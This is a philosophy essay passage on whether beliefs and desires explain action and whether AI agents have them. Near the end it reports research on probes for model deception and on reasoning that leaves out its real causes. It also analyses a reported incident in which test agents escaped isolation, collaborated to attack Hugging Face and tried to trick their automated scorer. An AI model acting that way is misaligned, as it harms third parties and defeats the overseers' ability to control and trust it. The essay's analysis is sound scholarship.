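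The model also has to explain how people choose which of their reasons to act on. Kieran Setiya says that a man with several reasons for writing a book can decide to write it for the satisfaction and not for a kind of immortality. Sinhababu replies that a desire about *which* desire to act on can hold the others back. He adds that this often fails. When a rich, kind king proposes to a poor woman, she may long to accept for his kindness alone, but she can't, because she knows she would refuse him if he were a commoner. Sinhababu's reply is good because it uses only desires and beliefs and correctly predicts that we can't choose to act for just any reason.

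Sinhababu mainly argues that his theory is simpler, because his opponents must also admit that desires direct attention and grow stronger with vivid images. He allows that aliens, or machines built on Bratman's theory, might have intentions that are not made of desires and beliefs. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks him for a clearer account of how intention differs from practical reasoning.

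Carruthers thinks that human intentions are "cold" states with no feeling. In *The Will*, he says that cognitive scientists need a notion of intention that doesn't reduce to anything else, and that they often study it as "prospective memory". When a student's goal of studying competes with a desire to play a video game, the goal directs her attention to the textbook and suppresses thoughts of the game. If she does consider playing, she notices that it would frustrate her goal, and noticing this feels bad.

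This is a plausible account of how an intention resists reconsideration. Whether it adds a third kind of state depends on how broadly we use "desire". Carruthers distinguishes goals from the desires that involve pleasure. But most defenders of the model use "desire" in a broad sense, which includes a state that favours studying and combines with a belief about where the textbook is. They can therefore say that an intention is a desire with a special role.

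Carruthers also thinks that some of what we call beliefs are intentions. In *Belief and Knowledge*, he follows Keith Frankish in arguing that when a juror weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty, she has often committed herself to thinking and acting as if he were guilty, and that this commitment has the wrong direction of fit to be a belief. This describes a barrister well, since she can commit herself to arguing that her client is innocent without believing it. But the juror would presumably be astonished by proof of the defendant's innocence, which suggests that she has the belief as well as the commitment.

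### Actions done for no reason

A professional tennis player starts to return a fast serve before he is conscious of where the ball is going. Afterwards he may say that he saw the heavy topspin and decided to hit the ball down the line. Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, says this is false if the player means that he consciously saw the spin and then made a decision. Carruthers thinks that many other actions also involve no reasons:

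- the detailed movements that we make in everyday tasks, which a part of the visual system guides
- habits
- expressions of emotion, such as a look of disgust
- actions that emotions cause directly and that only seem to have a goal, such as turning to run from a sudden threat

Carruthers adds many acts of speech to these actions in *Explaining our Actions* (2025). In *Illusions of Intentionality* (2025), he argues that we overlook how common such actions are because we so easily supply reasons for them, even when they are our own.

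The belief-desire model doesn't require beliefs and desires to be conscious, so the tennis player alone doesn't refute it. Its defenders could say that he had an unfelt belief about the spin and an unfelt desire to hit the ball down the line. We could test this by checking whether the supposed belief combines with his other beliefs. Suppose he learns between games that his opponent has hurt her ankle and can't run to her left. If his fast returns immediately start going to her left, his beliefs and desires are at least shaping them. If they change only after weeks of practice, it is more likely that training has linked the sight of a certain serve to a certain stroke.

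We can test habits in a similar way. Suppose Nora decides to give up sugar because she no longer likes sweet tea, but still spoons it into her cup. If a desire for sweet tea had been causing her to add sugar, she should have stopped when she lost that desire. A defender of the model could say that she still has an unfelt desire for sugar. This would be reasonable if she had also started lingering outside the cake shop, but if adding sugar to her tea is the only sign of the desire, "desire" is just another name for the habit.

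Emotional reactions are even harder to fit into the model. A woman might jerk her hand away from a plastic cockroach that she put on the table herself. To explain this by a belief, we would have to say that for a second she believed the cockroach was dirty or dangerous, contrary to what she knew.

Defenders of the model could supply a suitable unfelt belief and desire in every such case, but that would make the model untestable. If they accept Petersson's rule that a desire we attribute should explain more than one piece of behaviour, some fast responses may turn out to involve unfelt beliefs, but the recoil from the cockroach and the spoonful of sugar probably don't. Defenders would do better to say that the model covers only actions done for reasons, which is all that Davidson offered to explain. Carruthers would reply that this leaves out much of what people do, and that our skilled and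 emotional actions are as much our own as the ones we think about.

His list also weakens a persuasive example of unfelt beliefs and desires. The woman who eats while absorbed in a book may reach for her plate out of habit, with her visual system guiding her hand. But she stops when she is full, which suggests a desire. It would help to know whether she would leave the grapes alone, without looking up, if someone had told her earlier that they were sour. Nora's hurried walk to the shop is a better example, because her belief about the closing time combined with a new thought about the hour.

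### Bending a finger

Someone who drives to the station because she wants to get there must believe that driving will take her there. In *Belief, Desire, and Action*, McGinn argues that she needs no such belief to bend her finger. She wants to bend it and does, without thinking of contracting her forearm muscles as a good means of doing so. McGinn says the same of swallowing, walking and adding numbers in one's head. Even an action that depends on a belief about means, such as driving to the station, includes basic movements that don't.

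A defender could reply that she believes that by bending her finger she will bend her finger. Sinhababu (2008) considers this reply in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* and finds nothing in our experience of moving to suggest that such a trivial belief plays any part. The reply is also hard to test, because it is hard to imagine a person who lacked the belief. He therefore defines the Humean theory so that every action needs a desire, and leaves open whether every action needs a belief. This concedes little, because Nora still needs a belief to walk to the kitchen rather than the garden, even if she needs none to move her legs.

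McGinn also thinks that people can act on a belief without a desire. His example is a man who applies to medical school because his upbringing has convinced him that medicine is his calling, when he really wants opera. But the man presumably wants to follow his calling, whatever it is, or to please his parents. Either desire would combine with his false belief in the usual way.

McGinn asks how a desire could cause an action if the agent were completely ignorant of it, and says that even an unconscious desire must somehow be recognised. Any cause of an action must affect whatever controls the agent's movements, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a belief about the desire. Russell's jilted man could be restless without knowing that he wanted revenge.

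### Can a belief move us by itself?

A woman visits a tedious uncle in hospital because she judges that she ought to, though it doesn't seem to her that she wants to go. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something good, or judging that we have reason to do it, can move us without any earlier desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such judgements also raise an objection to the action-based theory of desire. The woman is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her to the hospital, so the theory counts her judgement as a desire and fails to distinguish the two.

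A defender of that theory can deny that beliefs ever move us by themselves, but he needs an independent reason to do so. Alternatively, he can add something to the definition of desire that judgements lack, such as a disposition to feel pleasure.

Sinhababu's Humean theory has two parts. Every action needs a desire, and reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire she already has. Without the second part, the woman's judgement could produce a new desire to visit her uncle, and reasoning could then lead her to act without starting from any desire she already had. Michael Smith allows something like this. He thinks that if a person believes she would want something if she were fully rational, the belief can lead her to want it.

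Much of moral philosophy depends on who is right. It is plausible that moral judgements are beliefs, that they motivate the people who make them, and that beliefs alone motivate nobody. But these claims can't all be true if a moral judgement is enough to motivate a person. Sinhababu keeps the claim that beliefs alone motivate nobody, and concludes that if the woman's judgement is a belief, she could have made it and felt no inclination to go.

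To defend this, he argues that desires, besides moving us to act, direct our attention and cause pleasure when we come to expect what we want and displeasure when we start to doubt that we will get it. Suppose the woman keeps looking at the clock, worries when her bus is late, and is relieved when it comes. A desire to do what is right would explain all of this and also her visit. McDowell and Scanlon could reply that anyone who judges that she ought to be somewhere will naturally worry about being late. But we already explain most worries about late buses by desires, so it is simpler to explain hers the same way.

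This is a better argument than defining desire as whatever moves us, because evidence could count against it. If people regularly did their duty with no trace of pleasure, worry or relief, Sinhababu would have to admit that they acted without a desire. Some philosophers find such a person easy to imagine. That does not refute a theory about how human beings are in fact motivated, but it means the theory needs support from psychology as well as examples.

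### Lewis's argument about desire and goodness

Another way to give belief control over action is to say that desire *is* a kind of belief. David Lewis tested a precise version of this idea, which he called "Desire as Belief". For any proposition A:

V(A) = C(A is good)

V(A) is how much a rational person values A being true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is her credence. To keep things simple, Lewis ignored degrees of goodness.

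As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains, Lewis added the assumption that learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values it. After she learns A, her credence that A is good is C(A is good | A), so by the equation this is how much she then values A. It must equal how much she valued A before. Therefore:

C(A is good | A) = C(A is good)

In other words, learning whether A is true must not change how likely she thinks A is to be good. Ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Suppose A is the claim that the council has closed the high street to cars. Nora starts with four equally likely cases: the street is closed or open, and closing it would do good or it wouldn't. Then a reliable cynic tells her that if closing the street would do no good, the council has certainly closed it. This rules out the case where the street is open and closing it would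 do no good, and leaves the other three equally likely.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and closing it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Closed, and closing it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Open, and closing it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Open, and closing it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, Nora's credence that closing the street is good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given that the street is closed. Afterwards, closing it is good in two of the three remaining cases, so her credence rises to 2/3. But the street is closed in only two of those cases, and closing it is good in one of them, so her credence given that the street is closed is still 1/2. By the equation, she should now value the closure at 2/3, but at 1/2 if she learns that it has happened. Yet learning that it has happened was not supposed to change how much she values it. So either the equation is false or Nora shouldn't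 revise her credences in the standard way. Lewis kept the standard way and rejected the equation.

Huw Price proposed equating her desire with her credence that the closure is good *given that it happens*. That credence is 1/2 throughout. According to Campbell, Lewis replied that this amounts to saying that all rational people want the same objective good. Lewis didn't try to refute that view. He was attacking a different one, which allows equally rational and well-informed people to want different things.

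Campbell argues that the table itself is a mistake. He derives from Lewis's own principles that if desire is belief in goodness, Nora's credence that closing the street is good must equal her credence that *something* good is the case given that the street is closed. The second credence is already conditional on the closure, so learning of the closure can't change it. Lewis had an earlier proof that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability like this. Campbell answers that relying on this proof would be a different argument, and that the proof is controversial.

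Other defenders question the assumption about learning. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) argue in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that how desirable something is can depend on how probable it is and whether it is true. People seem to care less about some things once they are sure of them, though they may just think about them less often. Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that Lewis's opponents could adopt a version of causal decision theory, or say that his result applies only to extremely idealised agents.

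Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis keeps the meaning of "good" fixed while Nora's credences change. If what is good depends partly on her state of mind, "closing the street is good" may express a different proposition after she hears from the cynic, and the two figures need not conflict. Lewis thought this too easy, because we could always find some proposition whose probability matched her desire, but we would have no reason to think it was about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that his opponents need not believe in objective goodness, and that several established ethical theories already make goodness or rightness depend on the agent's state of mind. This reply seems fair for people who hold such theories, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks goodness is the same for everybody.

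The simplest response is to give up the equation and keep most of the idea behind it. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, says that a rational person wants a thing in proportion to its *expected* goodness. If closing the street would do 10 units of good if the shops survive and 2 if they fail, and Nora thinks the two outcomes equally likely, its expected goodness is 6. Broome argues that this view is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

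Even if Lewis's argument succeeds, it refutes only the claim that the strength of a desire always equals a credence about goodness, which McDowell and Scanlon don't need. The woman's judgement that she ought to visit her uncle could lead her to go to the hospital even if the strength of her motivation didn't vary with her confidence that the visit was good.

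## Do artificial agents have beliefs and desires?

Philosophers developed the belief-desire model to explain people, and it doesn't fit even people perfectly. But we often explain machines the same way, as when someone says her satnav thinks she is on the motorway. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that this can be legitimate even for a thermostat.

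### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about other subjects or about its own beliefs. He also saw no need to say that it understands the concept of being too cold, since we supply the words that describe its beliefs.

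He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he found such talk natural when his own house got too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

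Such explanations are more useful for complicated programs. In the 1970s, many people often shared one computer, and a program divided its time among them. If the program wouldn't run a user's job, McCarthy suggested, perhaps it believed that the user had just had a turn or had used up his quota. An engineer could test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the program worked. Even an engineer with a complete listing of the program might need such hypotheses, because simulating everything it did could take far too long.

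John Searle objected that this view attributes beliefs far too readily. He thought the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies these facts is false. But McCarthy didn't think every machine has beliefs. He found it hard to ascribe any to a car, although cars are more complicated than thermostats. He later compared leaving out the simplest cases, such as thermostats, to starting the number system at two.

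Ascribing beliefs only where it is useful answers the charge that everything would have beliefs, but an ascription can be useful without being literally true. Plumbers, for example, find it useful to say that water seeks its own level. Stich's test for belief is how freely a state combines with others. A woman who believes that a room is too cold may shut the window, fetch a jumper or apologise to her guests, depending on what else she believes and wants. A thermostat's state only sends a signal to the furnace, so by this test it is hardly a belief. McCarthy could accept most of this, because he ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and very few to a thermostat.

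### Software with a store of desires

Some programmers have built software with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. They took the idea from Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions settle what a person will do. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the design in *BDI Agents*, where one of their examples is a system for managing the aircraft arriving at Sydney airport. A typical program of this kind keeps four stores:

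- beliefs, such as "the kettle is empty", which it updates from its sensors
- desires, such as "Nora has tea"
- plans, each with a list of steps, the result they should produce, and the conditions under which they should work
- intentions, which are the plans it has adopted and not yet finished

The program runs in a cycle. It updates its beliefs, looks for plans that would satisfy a desire and whose conditions it believes are met, adopts one as an intention, and carries out the next step. It also drops any desire it believes it has satisfied or can't satisfy.

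Suppose Nora asks a kitchen robot of this kind for tea. The robot adds "Nora has tea" to its desires and finds two plans with that result. One is to boil water and use the tea in the tin, if there is some. The other is to buy tea first, if the tin is empty and the shop is open. The robot believes there is tea in the tin, so it adopts the first plan, fills the kettle and boils the water, without considering the shop again. Then it opens the tin and its camera detects nothing inside. It corrects its belief and drops the plan, but keeps the desire. The conditions for the other plan now hold, so it sets off for the shop. If Nora calls out that she would rather have water, it deletes the desire and turns back.

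Calling one of the robot's stores "desires" doesn't make its contents desires. If we renamed the stores List 1 to List 4, the robot would make tea exactly as before. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers would name a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understood something. He suggested naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

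But this also means that the case for saying the robot has desires never depended on the label. The entry "Nora has tea" sends the robot to the kettle when it believes there is tea and to the shop when it believes there isn't, and the entry stops having these effects once Nora has her cup. That makes it a desire under Stalnaker's definitions. The case for saying the robot has beliefs is weaker. It now believes that the tin is empty, but unless a programmer has written a suitable rule, it won't infer that Nora can't offer her guest tea. It has something much more like a belief than the thermostat does, but only about a few subjects and for a few purposes.

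### The case for language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents", a newer kind of software, have both beliefs and desires according to leading theories. A language agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to produce fluent replies to text. A surrounding program gives the model a memory and lets it observe and act.

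Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records in English sentences what the resident observes. It then has a language model rate how important these memories are, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

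The sentences in this resident's memory are the natural candidates for its beliefs, and the sentences that specify what it wants are the natural candidates for its desires. On the action-based theory, it wants to hold a party because it is disposed to do what would bring one about if its memories were true. An interpretationist can add that little besides this goal connects a long series of conversations. Fodor required sentences that have a meaning and cause behaviour, and the resident's sentences do both. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the residents' language of thought is English. The residents also seem to count as believers on Lewis's functionalism, since their designers built the memory to do what we ordinarily say beliefs and desires do.

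Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that some theories conflict with their view. If the residents feel nothing, they are borderline believers at best on Schwitzgebel's theory, and they have no desires on the pleasure-based theory. A theory that defined belief by the details of human psychology might exclude them too. In reply, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine meeting an advanced species of aliens. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether their brains could produce consciousness. This is persuasive, though someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will say that we should then also doubt whether the aliens have beliefs.

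Their treatment of Fodor's view seems too quick. Nora might write "I want to run a marathon" in her diary and never buy running shoes. Similarly, a sentence in a resident's memory matters only because the language model responds to it in the right way, so the resident's behavior depends mostly on the model. Much of what the resident takes for granted, such as that guests need to know where a party is, may not be written in its memory. A good test would be to change one sentence, such as the one giving the party's date, and see whether the invitations, the shopping and the rest of the week's plans change to match.

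Another worry is that the argument would apply to much simpler things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that there is a spectrum of complexity from microbes to adult humans, and they place language agents close to humans and self-driving cars much further away. They also doubt that a language model without a memory and plans has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

### Characters and the model that plays them

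An actor playing Macbeth says he sees a dagger, but he doesn't believe there is one. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest thinking of chatbots in a similar way. If a chatbot says it is afraid of being switched off, the model may only be producing what a certain character would say. They use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a model differs from a person. A person thinks of an object, gives answers that fit it and then reveals it. If we ask a model to reveal its object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time. Each object fits the earlier answers, so the model seems never to have settled on one.

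On this view, the resident of Smallville is a character who wants a party, and the model doesn't want one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini face a related objection about fiction. Suppose a novelist invents characters with detailed beliefs and desires, and works out what each would do. If playing the right role is enough for having beliefs, her characters seem to have them. To avoid this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a thing has mental states only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette fails this condition because explaining its movements requires mentioning what its puppeteer means it to do. They think Microsoft fails too, because it can sue Google only if some lawyer files the papers with Microsoft's lawsuit in mind.

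This condition causes trouble for their own example. A language model that works out what a resident planning a party would do next is quite like the novelist. If the model has thoughts about what the resident would do, the resident is its marionette and has no beliefs. If the model has no thoughts, there is no puppeteer, and the resident may have beliefs. It would be odd if less thinking inside the resident made a stronger case that it has beliefs.

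The best reply is probably to treat the model and its memory together as one agent, as we can treat Peacocke's puppet and its computer as one. An actor playing Macbeth has desires of his own, such as to be paid, that explain why he is on stage. If a model has no desires of that kind, and one character's goals guide everything it does for weeks, there is little point in saying that the goals belong only to the character. But this reply is weak for a chatbot that plays a pirate in one conversation and a nurse in the next.

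### Looking for beliefs inside a model

What a model says may belong to a character, so it would help to look inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to interpret a system's internal workings as beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. His most ambitious goal is "thought logging", or keeping a record of all the relevant attitudes a system has over time. A log for Nora's robot might show that the robot wanted her to have tea, was confident there was some in the tin, and lost this confidence at ten past four.

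Chalmers thinks that existing methods are a long way from this. Researchers can train a "probe", a simple formula that uses measurements of a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether the sentence it is reading is true. But they have to decide in advance what to look for. A probe that detects the concept of tea also doesn't show whether the model believes there is tea, wants some, or is merely reading about it.

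*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as something like a belief. It should usually be accurate on subjects the model knows about. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a claim and its opposite as true. It should work in the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to do. A probe can be accurate without finding a state that meets the last condition. It might pick out a pattern that correlates with truth but has no effect on the model, or detect what people commonly say.

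In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between what a model says and what it represents. They trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. A probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations.

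This suggests that the model's internal activity differs when it produces statements that contradict information it has. But the probe may have detected the idea of deception, which would also be active if the model were writing a story about a liar. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model believed the opposite of its statements.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing use. They gave models false information and tested how deeply the models took it in. Suppose we teach a model that a certain bridge has closed. If the model believes this, it should not only repeat the claim but also plan routes that avoid the bridge, expect more traffic elsewhere, and hold to the claim when someone challenges it. Putting the false claims in the model's instructions, or editing a small part of the network, didn't have such deep effects. Training the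 model on many invented documents that presupposed the claims often did, and tests with probes then showed that the model represented the claims much as it represented real knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile.

This is some of the better evidence that language models have states like beliefs, because a false claim the model picked up in one setting affected its answers in others. It also shows that getting a model to assert something is not enough for belief.

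### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines which internal states a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand passages of text, makes the model more likely to output that word at some point. They ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

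In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby" and left everything else alone, the model said it had thought of rugby. To find out whether these patterns have a special role in what the model reports, they split the model's representation of a concept in two. The part made of reportable patterns accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the representation. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in only 5%.

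The model also uses these patterns for tasks other than answering questions about itself. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active, although the model wrote only the sentence. In another test, it continued a story set in the past using verbs in the right tense, but the pattern for "past" never became active. When the researchers asked *when* the story took place, the pattern appeared for the same text. So the information about tense guided what the model wrote in both cases, but it was available for report only when the model was asked about it. When the model was just continuing the story, the information was rather like the shift in Julesz's dots, which affects how things look to people who can't say that anything has shifted.

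These results also bear on the role-play view. Models first learn to predict text, and companies then train them to behave as a helpful assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this later training. After the training, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared among the reportable patterns while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played some other character, the pattern for "fictional" became active. This suggests that the model treats the assistant differently from the other characters it plays, which makes it more reasonable to call the assistant's goals the model's own. It doesn't prove that they are, because the model may be like an actor who knows one part much better than the rest.

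A state may be reportable without being felt. Gurnee and colleagues define reportable states entirely by what the model can do with them, and take no position on whether the model has any experience. When Nora says her tooth hurts, we have good reason to think she feels something, partly because she resembles us in many other ways. A language model has learned from the writing of people who do have feelings, so it could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything.

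Some theories would close this gap. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes at once. If that were enough for feeling, these results would be evidence that the model feels something. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that the memory of a Smallville resident may already meet this condition, which makes it doubtful that the condition is enough. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the resemblance to the brain is incomplete, because information in the brain loops back, whereas what they observed happens in a single pass through the network. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says, someone could hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness. A robot might also have the consciousness, beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding language.

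### Does a model have stable preferences?

Ramsey's method recovers a person's desires from her choices if the choices fit together well enough. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, putting each question in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ²:

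P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If A has an average utility of 1, B has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

Utilities of this kind better explained the choices of more capable models. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time. The value they put on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead of offering two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

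This is more order than we would expect from random answers, but a well-informed actor could also give coherent answers about what Macbeth would prefer. The results may depend on how researchers ask the questions, too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the cultural values of leading models in *Randomness, Not Representation*, and found that the values changed a great deal when they asked the same questions in different formats. A person's answers also depend on how we ask, but usually not so much that we doubt whether she has any preferences.

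Evidence that a model desires something is stronger if the model will give something up to get it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did in a virtual environment, where they could choose topics of conversation and some choices carried costs or rewards. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Rewording a questionnaire about wellbeing changed their answers. So these models seem to have some preferences that affect both what they say and what they do, though these are less stable than most people's.

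### Why did OpenAI's agents break in?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

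They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer of their tests worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal solutions. They based this on the agents' actions, messages, and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. They had a language model label the motives expressed by each of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

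Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they soon found an improper way to produce the codes that counted as answers. If they had wanted only the codes, they could have stopped there. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way. An ordinary belief-desire explanation, based on this false belief, accounts for why they put so much effort into making their work look legitimate. Beliefs and desires also explain a change in the behaviour of one agent that coordinated many of the others. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task, and it seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection.

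The figures are less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully, and they found the model doing the labelling often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answers to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models were older than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but the newer models' reasoning could also omit a cause, just as the shoppers explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position.

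The agents' apparent desire to help other agents is especially uncertain. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and wrote that they were doing it for their peers. But one researcher pointed out that in some cases the agents had been trained to collaborate, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. To tell a desire to help from a trained habit of compliance, we would need to know whether they also helped when nobody had asked, and whether they found new ways to do it. Many did share discoveries that were of no use to themselves, which is some evidence of a desire to help, but none of this behavior shows whether they felt anything.

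### Can satisfying a desire benefit something that feels nothing?

According to the desire theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Its supporters often ask us to imagine a machine that would give someone any experiences she liked but prevent her from satisfying her desires in the real world. Many people think that her life in the machine would be worse, however good it felt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that how well a life goes doesn't depend only on how it feels. If satisfying a desire can benefit a person without changing her experience, they see no reason why it couldn't benefit an agent that has no experiences.

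Many philosophers reply that only a conscious being can be better or worse off, because nothing can be good *for* a thing that has no subjective point of view. They can accept that how well Nora's life goes depends on more than her feelings, and still hold that it can't go well or badly unless she is able to feel something.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini challenge the view that a life can go well or badly only for a conscious being. They imagine a being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. It is now conscious, but it would be strange if this made its satisfied desires start to benefit it. The same seems true if they give it a constant mild pleasure unrelated to what it wants. They also point out that a woman who woke to find that she had got something she wanted could naturally say that her life had improved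 while she was asleep. Lee replies that she need only be *capable* of consciousness for her life to improve. But then a being that could have been conscious and never was would also have a life that went well or badly, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this removes most of the appeal of requiring consciousness.

The white field example is a good argument against the claim that any consciousness at all is enough. But an opponent could say that the desire itself must involve feeling, or at least that whoever has the desire must be disposed to feel something about its object. The white field would then be irrelevant, and the sleeping woman would still benefit, since she would be glad to hear the news. Eden Lin has suggested that only special kinds of desire matter for wellbeing, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this ad hoc.

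There is, however, an independent reason to think some desires don't matter. Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he finds, with no obvious benefit to himself. Heathwood explains the lack of benefit by saying that the man is disposed to turn radios on but isn't genuinely attracted to their being on, and that only genuine attraction counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent without feelings could still be genuinely attracted to something if it acted on reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, rather than from compulsion or habit. But suppose having radios on *is* one of the man's basic goals, and he carefully plans how to reach more of them. He still takes no pleasure in the thought of their being on, and it is hard to see how better planning could make each radio good for him. The natural explanation is that he has no feeling for what he is doing. If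 so, a resident of Smallville doesn't benefit from its party either, however carefully it plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer another argument for people who think morality exists to help those with different goals live together. We could make and keep agreements with an unfeeling agent, as we do with each other, so perhaps we should count its interests. This is a good reason to keep such agreements, but a country can have reasons to keep an agreement with a corporation without thinking that the corporation's life can go well or badly.

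I find the case against unfelt benefits stronger, but the example of the radios isn't decisive. Someone could say that the man lacks a *reason* to want the radios on, or that his goal doesn't fit with anything else he cares about, and neither of these is obviously a matter of feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think there is a significant probability that some AI systems have wellbeing, though they don't claim to have proved it. They conclude that we should be very cautious about how we treat such systems.

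Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down. If unfelt desires matter, this was a loss to each agent that still wanted to pass its test, though Hugging Face's interest in stopping them easily outweighed it. If only felt desires matter, the agents lost nothing unless they could feel.
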